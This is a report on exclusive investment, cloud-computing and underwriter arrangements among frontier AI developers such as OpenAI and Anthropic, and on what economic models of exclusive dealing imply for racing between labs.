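# Exclusive investment deals and their effect on racing between AI developers

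## What exclusive investment deals are and how they could change a race

In an exclusive investment deal, someone who supplies or raises money for one company agrees, sometimes under pressure, not to do the same for its rivals. Two leading artificial intelligence companies have sought such deals. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, asked investors in 2024 not to invest in five competitors, according to Hu, Tong and Cai in *OpenAI asks investors to avoid five AI startups including Sutskever's SSI*. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, first sold shares to the public in November 2026. It had asked some bankers on that sale not to work with named rivals for six months afterwards, as Wang and Vinn (2026) reported in *Exclusive-Like SpaceX, Anthropic ran an unusual IPO process, chafing some bankers*.

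Both companies are frontier developers, or labs, which train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Their competition is a race if reaching a capability first brings an extra reward, so that each developer gains by speeding up. The worry is that developers in a race will do less safety work, such as testing a model before release and holding it back when the tests go badly. A deal that keeps money from a rival might remove that rival from the race, but it might also make the remaining developers speed up.

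### The cost of staying at the frontier

More than half of a lab's spending goes on computing power, or compute: specialised chips, the buildings that house them and the electricity that runs them. Labs buy so much because they expect larger computations to yield better models. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this a bet, and reports that developers had already announced hundreds of billions of dollars of data centre investment based on it.

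Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates in its running collection *The finances of AI* that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, a rate of close to $40 billion a year. The company spent $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI also reports that OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of compute for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. So competing at the frontier in 2026 costs an independent lab something like $40 billion to $50 billion a year in compute, before staff. Estimates for Google and Meta, which also run frontier labs, are looser because outsiders cannot see how those companies divide their chips between the lab and the rest of the business.

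Only part of this money is racing effort, meaning resources a developer puts into getting ahead rather than into safety work or serving customers. In Epoch AI's breakdown of Anthropic's 2025 spending, Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on compute for research and development and $2.7 billion on compute for answering users' requests. Reaching the frontier also costs much more than a single training run. OpenAI used about $5 billion of research compute in 2024, and Epoch AI estimates that only roughly $500 million of it went to the final training runs for the models it released. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and other research.

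Anthropic comes close to covering all these costs from sales. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) gives figures from the company's S-1, the document an American company files before listing its shares. Revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, and operating expenses were about $17 billion. In the second quarter, Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million (Parekh, 2026, *AI*). OpenAI was further from covering its costs in 2025, when its reported accounts showed revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors).

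But even a lab that covers its running costs has a timing problem, because someone has to build the data centres before the customers arrive. Epoch AI estimates that a typical one-gigawatt site costs $38 billion up front. Parekh counts about $800 billion of compute commitments in Anthropic's filing. Franzen points out that a single equipment lease accounts for $125.2 billion of rent over five years, while 80% of the company's revenue comes from usage-based sales, much of it without any long-term commitment from the customer. A month before the public filing, Dina (2026), in *'We must pay Google the difference'*, put the compute that Anthropic largely cannot cancel at $518 billion. Outside capital funds a lab during the years between signing for capacity and earning from it.

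### Who supplies the money

Venture capital funds, which buy stakes in private companies, are the traditional source of investment. Altimeter, Dragoneer, Greenoaks and Sequoia led the $65 billion funding round that Anthropic (2026) announced in May. GIC and Temasek from Singapore and MGX from Abu Dhabi also invested in the round. These are sovereign funds, which invest on behalf of states.

The largest investments come from strategic investors, companies that also sell to or buy from the developer they fund. OpenAI (2026) announced a $122 billion round in March. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) reports that Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion of it, and Nvidia and SoftBank $30 billion each. These three companies account for nine-tenths of the total. Amazon rents out computing power and Nvidia sells chips, so some of what they invest can come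 back to them as revenue.

AI labs gained access to public markets in 2026. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that SpaceX, which owns the lab xAI, listed its shares in June, and that OpenAI may follow Anthropic onto the market in 2027. Google, whose shares have traded for two decades, announced plans to raise $80 billion for its AI buildout, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). A lab inside Google or Meta can draw on its parent's profits and borrowing, so no venture fund's promise could directly affect it.

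Labs also rely on debt, though the borrower is often a separate company that buys the equipment and leases it to the lab. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes a deal in which investors led by Apollo-managed funds committed $34.5 billion to buy Google's AI chips for Anthropic's use. If Anthropic stops paying, the chip company Broadcom covers most of the possible losses on $30 billion of that debt. Most of the debt Broadcom backs pays 5.75% interest. The other $4.5 billion pays 8.5%, partly because those lenders are also repaid last. A supplier can therefore make financing cheaper for one lab than for another, without lending any money itself, by agreeing to cover losses only for the first lab's lenders.

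### Why investors want several labs, and why a lab may object

Venture investors used to avoid backing direct competitors, but that custom has weakened. According to WIRED's *OpenAI and Anthropic May Be Rivals, but Investors Aren’t Picking Sides* (2026), about 90 venture firms and other money managers have invested in both companies. An investor who cannot tell which lab will win can buy a stake in each, so that gains on the winner cover losses on the loser. "Why wouldn't you want to be in both Pepsi and Coke?" one investor asked WIRED. The economist Steve Kaplan told the magazine that investors are afraid of missing the next big thing. The labs also need so much money that they rely on an overlapping pool of investors, according to Bloomberg's *VCs Break Taboo by Backing Both Anthropic, OpenAI in AI Battle* (2026).

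A lab has two main reasons to dislike this. The plainer one is that its investor's next cheque may buy chips for a competitor. The other concerns secrets. Private companies often give their direct investors business data that a listed company would never disclose, as Tiger Brokers' *Capital Shows No Allegiance* explains, and a fund with stakes in two labs may hear the plans of both. Leaks of this kind could be expensive. If most research spending goes on finding out what works, Epoch AI observes, a competitor who learns the answer could reproduce the result for a fraction of the original cost. (Common ownership, the same investor holding stakes in competing companies, may also dull an owner's appetite for a fight between them, which would be a worry for customers more than for the labs.)

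The two objections call for different remedies, because stopping an investor from financing a rival does not stop them from sharing confidential information, or vice versa.

### Four forms of exclusivity

A flat ban is the most direct way to keep money from a rival. The investor agrees not to fund certain companies, which are either listed by name or covered by a general description such as "developers of large language models". If the ban is in a contract, the lab can go to court over a breach. If it is only a request, as OpenAI's was in 2024, the investor's reason to comply is the hope of getting shares in the next round, which can be a strong inducement when many more people want shares than can have them. In either case, the ban covers only investors who accept it, so the rival can still seek money from everyone else.

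A milder arrangement lets the investor fund rivals, but if it does, it loses its information rights, the contractual right to receive confidential information from the company it has already funded. Without that information, a fund has trouble valuing its shares and deciding whether to buy more. The penalty matters most to investors who follow a company closely and doesn't affect passive investors, who have no role in running the company and no privileged information to lose. The penalty protects secrets well, but it deters investors from funding a rival only if they value the information more than the second stake.

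Exclusivity can also apply to computing power instead of money. A cloud company invests in a lab, and either the lab agrees to buy compute only from that company or the company agrees to reserve capacity for the lab. These deals don't restrict who can fund whom, so their effect on capital is indirect. Other cloud companies have less reason to invest in a lab that won't become their customer, and when chips are scarce, other labs can't rent the reserved capacity at any price. A close relationship is not necessarily exclusive. Anthropic describes Amazon's cloud business as its primary cloud provider and training partner, but it also offers its models on Google's and Microsoft's clouds, and Amazon is also the largest investor in OpenAI's March round.

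Limits on bankers are the weakest of the four. In a share sale, the banks draw up the terms and find the buyers, who supply most of the money. A rival that cannot hire a particular banker faces some delay and perhaps a less experienced team, but any investor can still buy its shares. Anthropic's restriction applied to core members of the deal teams, and the banks themselves could still serve competitors. People close to the sale told Wang and Vinn that Anthropic needed such a broad group of banks that it could not make each one choose between Anthropic and its competitors.

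This ranking assumes that everyone complies with each form of deal. In practice, a signed limit on bankers may well have more effect than a ban that investors feel free to ignore.

### Three meanings of "less racing"

People who hope that exclusive deals will calm the race, or fear that they will intensify it, may have different quantities in mind: the number of developers at the frontier, how much racing effort each of them makes, or the catastrophe probability, which is the chance that AI development ends in a disaster that harms every party.

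The number of labs in a race and their total effort can easily move in opposite directions. Suppose, with invented figures, that four labs each spend $40 billion a year on getting ahead, or $160 billion in all. One runs out of money, and the other three respond by raising their spending to $60 billion each. The race now has fewer labs, but total spending has risen to $180 billion. In general, when one of *n* equal labs drops out, total effort rises if each remaining lab multiplies its own by more than *n*/(*n* − 1). For four labs, that means an increase of more than a third. Whether real companies would respond like that, or would ease off with one fewer competitor, depends on their incentives, which this arithmetic doesn't cover.

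The probability of catastrophe can diverge from both. In the simplest case, each of *n* labs has the same independent chance *p* of causing the disaster, and the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With four labs at 5% each, that is 18.5%. Removing one lab lowers it to 14.3% if the others stay as careful as before. But if the remaining three become a little more reckless and each has a 7% chance, it rises to 19.6%, which is higher than with four labs. The formula also assumes that every lab gets its own opportunity to cause the disaster. If only the first lab to reach some capability can cause it, the number of labs has no direct effect, and the probability depends on how careful that lab was.

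More effort does not always mean more danger. A well-funded lab with a year's lead might spend heavily and still have time to stop and test, while two poorer, equally advanced labs might both skip the tests for fear of losing a month.

### From the contract to the risk

An exclusive deal can affect safety only through several steps, any of which may fail. First, the contract or the pressure has to turn away an investor who would otherwise have funded the rival. The rival's funding then falls only if nobody else supplies the money on similar terms. A lasting shortfall means less compute, since revenue and funding have allowed OpenAI and Anthropic to expand their compute faster than the world as a whole, as Epoch AI notes. A lab short of compute may close, sell itself to a competitor or fall behind the leaders. Each outcome leaves fewer developers at the frontier, though a lab that falls behind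 may catch up later. The remaining developers then reconsider how much effort to put into the race, with fewer competitors and perhaps a larger or smaller lead. The effect on safety depends on how much time and money those developers give to it, and on what they think they would lose by waiting.

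## What AI developers have asked of investors, cloud partners and bankers

### OpenAI's request to investors

OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in October 2024 at a valuation of $157 billion. Thrive Capital led the round with $1.3 billion, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI raises $6.6 billion, asks investors to avoid funding rivals* (2024), and the other reported investors included Microsoft, SoftBank, Nvidia and MGX. The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI expected its investors to commit fully to its business and was asking them not to back rivals, including Anthropic and xAI. Reuters reported that the list also included Safe Superintelligence, Perplexity and Glean.

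Only some of the five were competing to build the most capable model. Anthropic and xAI were training large language models. Safe Superintelligence was a new lab that had already raised about $1 billion. Its founder, Ilya Sutskever, had been OpenAI's chief scientist until that May. Perplexity sells an AI search engine, and Glean sells software that searches a company's own documents. Hu and colleagues took the inclusion of Perplexity and Glean as a sign that OpenAI planned to sell more tools directly to businesses and consumers. OpenAI was then projecting that its revenue would grow from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $11.6 billion in 2025. So the list looks like an attempt to protect sales as well as a lead in research. It did not include Google and Meta, whose labs don't depend on venture investors.

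The request had no legal force, and it exempted past investors and the investments they had already made. Fidelity, for example, already held stakes in both OpenAI and xAI. Venture firms customarily avoided backing direct competitors, but Hu and colleagues found it unusual that OpenAI had drawn up a list.

### Altman's sworn account

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave a different account under oath after Elon Musk and xAI sued OpenAI and asked the court to stop the company from making or enforcing any agreement not to invest in its competitors. In a declaration that appears in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025), Altman replied that it was false that investors could join the October 2024 round only if they gave up investing in competitors. He said he had not told any investor this and, to his knowledge,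 nobody else at OpenAI had either.

According to Altman, the restriction applied to investors who would have ongoing access to OpenAI's confidential information. OpenAI told them it would have to end that access if they made "non-passive investments" in its competitors. He said this was necessary to prevent misuse of the information, and that he understood it to be standard in the industry.

The two versions differ greatly in what a fund would give up by backing a rival. If OpenAI required its investors to stay out of xAI, a fund could not invest in both. On Altman's account, a fund could invest in both but would lose its information rights if its stake in xAI was non-passive. With a passive stake it would presumably lose nothing, although the passages the court quotes do not show how Altman distinguished passive from non-passive investments.

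xAI filed declarations that contradict him. One stated that it was "common knowledge" among investors that OpenAI made a promise not to fund competitors a condition of getting any shares. xAI's chief financial officer said that a large institutional investor had told him of the demand, and that a venture investor in OpenAI had refused to invest in xAI because of it. This is second-hand evidence from an interested party, and xAI could not produce a declaration from any investor. The court disregarded the declarations because xAI had filed them late, and denied the injunction without deciding whose account was true.

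Altman is an interested party too, and he could swear only to what he knew of his colleagues' conversations. His denial also covered only whether OpenAI had made exclusivity a condition of investing, whereas Hu and colleagues had reported a non-binding request. OpenAI could have put an information clause in some investors' contracts and told a wider group which companies it preferred them to avoid. That would fit most of the evidence, though not the claim that every investor had to promise exclusivity. It remains disputed whether OpenAI ever made that promise a condition of investing, and whether more than one investor turned a rival down because of what OpenAI said.

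### Anthropic's restrictions on bankers

Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026. Its 22 underwriters, the banks that market a company's new shares to investors, earned more than half a billion dollars in fees. Wang and Vinn reported that Anthropic asked some senior officers at these banks to sign legal documents barring core members of the deal team from working with rivals for six months after the listing. The rivals included OpenAI, the Chinese lab DeepSeek, the AI coding tool maker Cursor, and Hugging Face, which runs a site where developers share models.

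Anthropic also told some of the banks to put no more than four people on the deal, all senior. One person familiar with the process thought the limit came from fear of leaks, and said the banks found a way around it. The fear was reasonable, since Reuters had published many details of Anthropic's draft filing nearly four weeks before the filing became public. Anthropic sent most of the banks their documents through a service that recorded who had opened each page and stamped the banker's name on it. The six-month restriction may have had the same purpose, because a banker who had studied Anthropic's financial projections would be a useful adviser to OpenAI. Anthropic declined to comment.

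When direct competitors went public in the past, such as the ride-hailing companies Uber and Lyft or the property sites Trulia and Zillow, a bank could choose to work with one of them, partly because those deals were smaller and needed fewer banks. Anthropic needed too many banks for that, so it restricted individual bankers instead. If all 22 banks had kept to four people each, the restriction would have covered only 88 bankers.

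The restriction could still inconvenience a rival planning its own share sale. One banker who declined to sign said it was hard to find people who could promise to avoid Anthropic's peers, because several of those peers were also preparing to sell shares. If OpenAI lists in 2027, some of the people who most recently worked on selling a frontier developer's shares may be unavailable for part of its preparation.

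Anthropic could ask for this because investors wanted to buy many times more shares than it was selling. Jay Ritter, who studies share listings at the University of Florida, told Wang and Vinn that Anthropic and SpaceX had some market power over their underwriters. He expected the big banks to return to their usual practices with every other company, except perhaps OpenAI.

### Microsoft and OpenAI: exclusive in both directions

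OpenAI and Microsoft have the oldest exclusive terms in the industry. Much of the public detail comes from *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), an American competition agency. FTC staff obtained internal documents on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic.

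Microsoft became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider in 2019, and the two companies reaffirmed the arrangement in 2023. OpenAI had to run its research and products on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. In return, it had received $13.75 billion by October 2024, along with machines that nobody else could use. These included a supercomputer, announced in 2020, that Microsoft said was among the five largest publicly known in the world. Microsoft also held an exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology.

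The deal restricted Microsoft as well. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in Fortune that it barred the company from pursuing its own research on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that roughly matches people across most kinds of work. It also capped the computing power Microsoft could use to train a model. The bar on AGI research was to last until 2030, according to a report in The Information cited in The Decoder's *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030*.

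Of all the terms in this section, this bar most directly affected the number of developers in the race. Microsoft was one of the few companies that could have paid for a frontier lab out of its own profits, but it had agreed by contract not to spend money on AGI research, so it could not run one. It could still build smaller models, such as its Phi series, and it made deals with two other developers, Inflection and Mistral.

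Microsoft and OpenAI then dropped most of these terms in a little over a year. Scarce computing power was probably one reason. Microsoft had said in July 2024 that it did not have enough AI capacity, so a lab that could buy only from Microsoft could grow only as fast as Microsoft added capacity.

In January 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced that it had exchanged its exclusivity over new capacity for a right of first refusal, so OpenAI had to offer it each new order before going to another supplier. Microsoft had also approved OpenAI's plans to build its own capacity, mainly for research and training. Microsoft remained the only cloud provider for OpenAI's API, which other companies' software uses to access the models.

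The October agreement went further. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal, and OpenAI contracted to buy another $250 billion of Azure services (Microsoft, 2025). Microsoft became free to pursue AGI, alone or with other partners. If it used OpenAI's technology to do so before AGI arrived, its models still had to stay under a computing threshold, though one much larger than the systems then used to train leading models. Nine days later, Goldman and Kahn reported that Microsoft was launching a "superintelligence" team. Microsoft's entry so soon after an exclusive term ended is some evidence that the term had been holding it back.

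Amazon's investment in OpenAI put pressure on Microsoft's remaining exclusive rights. On the day OpenAI announced the deal, in February 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI issued a joint statement saying that Azure was still the exclusive cloud for "stateless" API calls, in which the model keeps no memory between requests. Any such calls that came from OpenAI's work with Amazon would also run on Azure. According to Index.vn, Amazon became the only outside cloud company with the right to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for businesses. OpenAI also added $100 billion over eight years to an existing $38 billion contract with Amazon's cloud.

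This arrangement lasted about two months. OpenAI wanted to offer more of its products on Amazon's cloud, and Microsoft worried that this would break their contract, according to The Decoder's summary of a report by The Information. OpenAI's chief revenue officer had complained in an April memo that the Microsoft partnership limited the company's reach among business customers. On 27 April, Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI could sell all its products on any cloud. Microsoft kept its licence until 2032, but the licence was no longer exclusive. Its remaining privilege is that OpenAI's products normally appear first on Azure. By October, OpenAI's models were on the three largest American clouds, as Slashdot's *OpenAI Models Are Now On All Three Major US Cloud Platforms* (2026) reported.

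### Amazon, Google and Nvidia

Anthropic's arrangements were looser from the start, because it took money from two competing cloud companies. By January 2025 Amazon had invested $8 billion and Google $2.55 billion, and both reportedly held non-voting shares. Anthropic had agreed to spend at least $4 billion on Amazon's cloud over five years and at least $3 billion on Google's. The Amazon spending figure excludes anything Anthropic promised in return for the second half of Amazon's investment.

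A spending commitment uses up money that a lab might have spent with another supplier, even though it does not forbid the lab to use one. Technical choices also make switching harder. Only Amazon's cloud offers Trainium chips, so a lab that writes its software for them has to rewrite part of it to leave. Moving can be slow. OpenAI was still shifting its systems to Azure in December 2020, 17 months after it signed with Microsoft.

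Some contracts also contained what FTC staff call parity terms. In at least one partnership, the developer could not release a new model on its own service before it was available on its partner's cloud, or keep a substantially better version for its own customers. The staff also found that more than one partnership limited the developer's dealings with other cloud companies. The published report conceals which companies agreed to which terms, so outsiders cannot confidently attribute the terms to Amazon or Google.

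These terms mostly restrict the lab, whereas OpenAI's 2024 request sought to restrict its investors. None of the published terms stops Amazon or Google from financing another lab. Google has its own lab. Amazon had completed its $50 billion investment in OpenAI by the end of July 2026, according to a Financial Times report cited in Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*. A cloud company has a good reason to keep this freedom, because an investment may bring it a large cloud commitment. One company in the FTC study listed that possibility first among its reasons for investing. One also noted that if its partner ran out of money, it could resell the computing capacity or use it itself.

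Exclusive deals may leave other developers short of chips. In 2023 one cloud company wrote internally that it could not serve a growing number of startups that needed chips for short periods and could not sign long contracts. FTC staff suggested that a cloud company with a stake in one lab might limit what it supplied to others. They did not assess whether any had done so, and a general chip shortage would have caused the same problem.

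Nvidia invested in OpenAI's rounds of October 2024 and March 2026. AI developers depend on Nvidia largely because of CUDA, the software that programmers use to run AI on its chips, which doesn't work with other makers' chips. Nvidia estimated in 2023 that four million software developers used it. CUDA makes it hard for a lab to switch to another chipmaker, but it doesn't prevent other labs from buying the same chips. Nvidia sells chips to everyone and gains when more labs compete, so it has less reason than a lab does to want that lab's rivals shut out.

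### The terms compared

| In whose favour | Who was bound | What the term ruled out | For how long | How binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024, as Hu and colleagues reported it | Investors in the $6.6 billion round | Funding Anthropic, xAI, Safe Superintelligence, Perplexity or Glean | No period reported | A request without legal force |
| OpenAI, 2024, as Altman described it | Investors with continuing access to confidential information | Non-passive investments in competitors | While the investor had access | Investors who broke it would lose the information and keep their shares |
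| Anthropic, 2026 | Core deal-team members at some of its banks | Work for rivals including OpenAI, Cursor, DeepSeek and Hugging Face | Six months after the listing | Signed legal documents; at least one banker declined |
| Microsoft | OpenAI | Using other clouds without Microsoft's consent | From 2019; loosened in January and October 2025, and ended for products in April 2026 | Contract, renegotiated three times |
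| OpenAI | Microsoft | Its own AGI research, and training models above a set size | Reportedly until 2030; lifted in October 2025 | Contract, ended early |
| Amazon | Anthropic | No outright ban made public; at least $4 billion of cloud spending required | Five years from 2023 | Contract |
| Google | Anthropic | No outright ban made public; at least $3 billion of cloud spending required | No period made public | Contract |
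| Amazon, 2026 | OpenAI | Distributing Frontier through other outside clouds | No period reported | Contract |

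## How exclusive contracts can starve a rival of capital

An investor who promises not to fund a rival gives up a chance to make money. According to the oldest argument in the economics of exclusive contracts, the investor will want to be paid for this, and the price will normally be more than the promise is worth to the company asking for it. Economists have been looking for exceptions since the 1980s. They have mostly studied customers rather than investors, in cases where a monopolist asks its customers to sign contracts not to buy from a competitor. The logic is easiest to see in that setting.

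### The Chicago objection

Aaron Director and Edward Levi set out the argument in 1956, and Richard Posner and Robert Bork developed it in the 1970s. Economists associate it with the Chicago School, which was sceptical of much competition law. Ramseyer and Rasmusen (2014) illustrate it in *Exclusive Dealing* with a shop that buys 30 units of a product at $10 each, which is also what a unit costs to make. One of several competing suppliers offers the shop an exclusive contract. The shop can foresee that once it signs, the supplier will raise the price to $25 and the shop will want only 15 units. It would pay $225 more for those 15 units and lose another $112.50 of benefit from the 15 it no longer buys, so it won't sign for less than $337.50. The supplier would earn only $225 from the contract, which is less than it would have to pay the shop to sign.

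Different figures would change the size of the $112.50 gap but not remove it. A monopoly price moves money from buyer to seller and also prevents some sales that would have benefited both, so the buyer loses more than the seller gains. Bork concluded that companies sign exclusive contracts for other, useful reasons, and that courts should leave the contracts alone.

The objection fails if the seller can avoid compensating someone the contract harms. In *Exclusive contracts and demand foreclosure*, Spector (2007) points out that in most of the later models, someone who loses from the contract has no part in negotiating it.

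### Making the newcomer pay

In a model that Philippe Aghion and Patrick Bolton published in 1987, a buyer and an established seller sign a contract without the competitor. In an example with invented figures, the buyer needs one machine, which the established seller can make for $50. A newcomer may appear next year and make it for $20. Without a contract, the newcomer would charge just under $50 and keep almost $30 as profit.

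Now the buyer and the established seller agree that the buyer will either buy the machine for $50 or pay a $25 penalty. To win the order, the newcomer has to cut its price to just under $25. The buyer still spends about $50 in total, but half of it goes to the established seller, even though it didn't make the machine. The two can share that $25 by lowering the contract price, so both are happy to sign.

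The newcomer still gets the order in this example, though it earns much less. But if its cost is $30, it can't sell for under $25 without losing money, so it stays away, even though it could make the machine for less than anyone else. Spector calls this exclusion "by mistake", because the buyer and seller set the penalty before they knew the newcomer's cost.

The scheme is fragile for two reasons. First, courts generally refuse to enforce penalties larger than the real loss, and a seller that fails to sell a $50 machine for $50 has lost nothing. Ramseyer and Rasmusen therefore regard the idea as mainly theoretical. Second, the parties could renegotiate. When the $30 newcomer appears, the buyer and the established seller would both do better by cutting the penalty to, say, $15 than by losing the newcomer. Spier and Whinston (1995), in *On the Efficiency of Privately Stipulated Damages for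 Breach of Contract*, found that renegotiation alone eliminates Aghion and Bolton's result, but that the result can return if the model also includes investment in the relationship.

### Signing because everyone else will

*Naked Exclusion* (Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley, 1991) shows how exclusive contracts can keep a competitor out without penalties. Naked exclusion means exclusion by contracts whose only purpose is to keep a rival below the scale it needs to survive. In the paper's opening example, a competitor has to serve 15 of 100 customers to cover its costs. If the monopolist signs up 86, only 14 remain and the competitor stays out. A customer who expects the others to sign therefore gains nothing by refusing, because there will be no competitor to buy from.

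Ramseyer and Rasmusen later added costs to their shop example, which now has 90 shops. Each supplier has fixed costs of $400 a year and makes its first 200 units for $8 each, so at a price of $10 it must sell 200 units to break even. If 89 shops sign with one supplier, the other suppliers can sell only to the last shop. A supplier that sold it 30 units would earn $60 towards its $400 of fixed costs, so the other suppliers close. The last shop then has to buy from the monopolist at $25 a unit. It would have done better to sign like the other shops and collect the $1 bonus. According to the Chicago objection, the monopolist would have had to pay $337.50 for that signature.

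The opposite outcome is just as stable. If every shop expects the others to refuse, a $1 bonus is far too small and nobody signs. Rasmusen and colleagues think the monopolist has some influence over which outcome occurs. It can set short deadlines so that customers have no time to confer, and simply making the offer may persuade customers that the plan will work. They concede that exclusion is unlikely if customers can talk easily, since all of them would prefer that nobody signed.

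But a seller that can offer customers different terms may not need them to be confused. Ilya Segal and Michael Whinston developed this point in a 2000 comment on the model. With the shop figures, a monopolist that keeps competitors out earns $225 from each of the 90 shops, or $20,250, which is just enough to pay 60 of them the full $337.50. If the monopolist can keep the competitor out by signing fewer than 60 shops, exclusion is profitable even when the shops coordinate perfectly. The remaining shops get no payment and still face the monopoly price.

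Ramseyer and Rasmusen describe another trick, which they credit to the papers that corrected their model. The seller pays each shop $1 for a promise that binds only if at least 77 of the 90 shops make it. A shop that expects the plan to fail can take the dollar without risk, so having every shop refuse is no longer a stable outcome.

Even so, naked exclusion is a special case. In a reply to Segal and Whinston, also titled *Naked Exclusion*, Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley (2000) accepted the Chicago view that such contracts normally cost too much. They argued only that exclusion can be profitable under certain conditions, one of which is that companies in the industry need a minimum scale.

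### When one free buyer is enough

Fumagalli and Motta (2006) argued in *Exclusive Dealing and Entry, when Buyers Compete* that competition between shops can defeat the plan. A shop that refuses to sign and buys cheaply from the newcomer can undercut the shops that signed and take their customers. Its orders then grow until they can support the newcomer on their own. No shop signs, because each expects this to happen.

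Economists disagree about how general this result is. Abito and Wright (2006), in *Exclusive dealing with imperfect downstream competition*, found that when suppliers charge a fixed fee as well as a price per unit, exclusion is the only outcome, however fiercely the shops compete. They traced part of the difference to Fumagalli and Motta's assumption that a shop pays a small fixed cost to stay open, which drives the signed shops out of business as soon as one shop refuses to sign. A later comment under the original title, *Exclusive Dealing and Entry, when Buyers Compete* (2009), reported errors in the analysis of fixed fees. With those corrected, exclusion occurs if economies of scale are large enough or if the newcomer's cost advantage is not too big.

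### From customers to investors

Most of these economists wrote about sellers and their customers. Rasmusen extended the argument to suppliers of inputs in 1989, and capital is an input. But these economists did not apply it to investors in AI developers, and the figures that follow are not theirs.

Suppose a leading lab wants to starve a rival of capital. The rival needs at least $30 billion to compete and would accept more. Ten investors could fund it, with $6 billion each. An investor gains $1 billion by funding the rival if the rival raises enough to survive, and gets its money back if the round fails. The rival needs five investors, so the leader has to sign six to exclusive contracts, leaving four with only $24 billion in total.

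Each investor must guess what the other nine will do. If it expects six or more of them to sign, the rival will fail anyway, and signing costs it nothing. If it expects five or fewer to sign, the rival can survive with its help, and signing costs it $1 billion. So the leader might get its six signatures for almost nothing or get none, depending entirely on what investors expect of each other.

If the investors agree to refuse, the leader has to pay six of them about $1 billion each, or $6 billion in total, to break the agreement. The other four lose $1 billion each and receive nothing. Those four could offer up to $4 billion to keep the six from signing, so ten investors who bargained as a single group would hold out for $10 billion.

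In general, with *n* investors who have *K* each and a rival that needs *F*, the leader must sign the smallest whole number of investors greater than *n* − *F*/*K*. The table gives some variations. The last column assumes that the leader pays each signer exactly what that signer gives up.

| Investors | Money each | Rival needs | Signatures required | Cost if investors coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
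| 10 | $6 billion | $30 billion | 6 | $6 billion |
| 30 | $6 billion | $30 billion | 26 | $26 billion |
| 30 | $2 billion, with a third of the gain | $30 billion | 16 | $5.3 billion |
| 10 | $6 billion | $10 billion | 9 | $9 billion |

Going from ten investors to thirty makes exclusion much harder, but only because the thirty have three times as much money. Signing thirty small investors with a combined $60 billion costs no more than signing ten large ones with the same total. The rival's protection depends on how much money is available in total compared with how much the rival needs.

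The leader may also gain by approaching investors one at a time. Rasmusen and colleagues analysed a version of their model in which each customer's decision is public and final. In the example with ten investors, suppose that removing the rival is worth $4.5 billion to the leader, less than the $6 billion needed to buy six signatures at $1 billion each. The leader could still buy two. It would then be willing to pay $4 billion for the remaining four, because the first $2 billion is already spent. An investor who refuses at that point doesn't save the rival, since the leader can buy someone else's signature, so it may as well sign for nothing. The first two investors can work this out, and on this logic all six sign for free. This result is fragile because it requires the leader to be able to make take-it-or-leave-it offers. If investors can bargain, one whose signature is decisive could demand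 most of what the leader stands to gain.

### Why the Chicago objection is weaker for investors

Investors who sign an exclusive contract with an AI developer give up only their share of a rival's profits. Any higher prices for AI fall on businesses and consumers who have no say in the contract, whereas customers who sign an exclusive contract with a monopolist pay the higher price themselves.

One seller usually earns more than two competing sellers would earn together. If a leader has only one rival, removing it can therefore be worth more to the leader than the rival's entire profit. The leader could then compensate all the rival's investors in full and still gain, even if no one has mistaken expectations.

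When a leader has several rivals, it shares the benefit of driving one out. If one of four labs closes, all three survivors benefit, but only the one that paid for the contracts bears the cost. A leader that pays $6 billion and captures a third of the benefit needs the total benefit to exceed $18 billion. Google would get its share without paying. Frontier AI has several well-funded developers, so this case probably describes it better than the case of a single rival, and paying for exclusivity looks like a poor investment.

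Some restrictions involve no payment. According to Sam Altman, under OpenAI's 2024 terms, an investor who took a non-passive stake in a competitor lost access to OpenAI's confidential information. That loss resembles the penalty in Aghion and Bolton's model. If an investor valued the information at $50 million and was considering a $1 billion stake in a competitor, the competitor would have to offer shares worth about 5% more for the same money. Unlike the seller in the model, OpenAI would not collect the $50 million, so it would gain only if the clause protected its secrets or discouraged the investment.

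A leader might discourage investment in a rival even without restricting its investors. *Anti-Competitive Financial Contracting*, by Giacinta Cestone and Lucy White, models how investors who own shares in an established company become less willing to fund a newcomer, because the newcomer's success would lower the value of those shares. Suppose an investor owns 5% of a leader worth $800 billion and could gain $1 billion by funding a rival. If a viable rival would reduce the leader's value by 3%, the investor would lose $1.2 billion on its existing stake, more than it would gain. Lending to the leader does not have the same effect, because a lender normally gets the same repayment as long as the borrower survives.

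In a 2024 lecture that Mahony reported, Cestone compared funding a newcomer to giving it access to an essential input. She had noted in *Corporate Financing and Product Market Competition* (1999) that a company's financing can be designed to commit its lender not to fund newcomers. But holding back protects an investor's existing stake only if nobody else funds the newcomer. Cestone and White found the effect strongest when there is little competition to supply capital.

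### What has to be true for exclusion to work

The leader needs to tie up most of the money that could reach the rival. This is easier when there are only a few large investors, because the leader can identify them all and negotiate with each. But small groups also coordinate more easily. Fumagalli and Motta (2008), in *Buyers' Miscoordination, Entry and Downstream Competition*, found that exclusion becomes less likely as the number of buyers falls, and that it never happens through miscoordination if there is only one. Having few large investors therefore favours the leader only if they don't talk to each other and nobody else could replace them.

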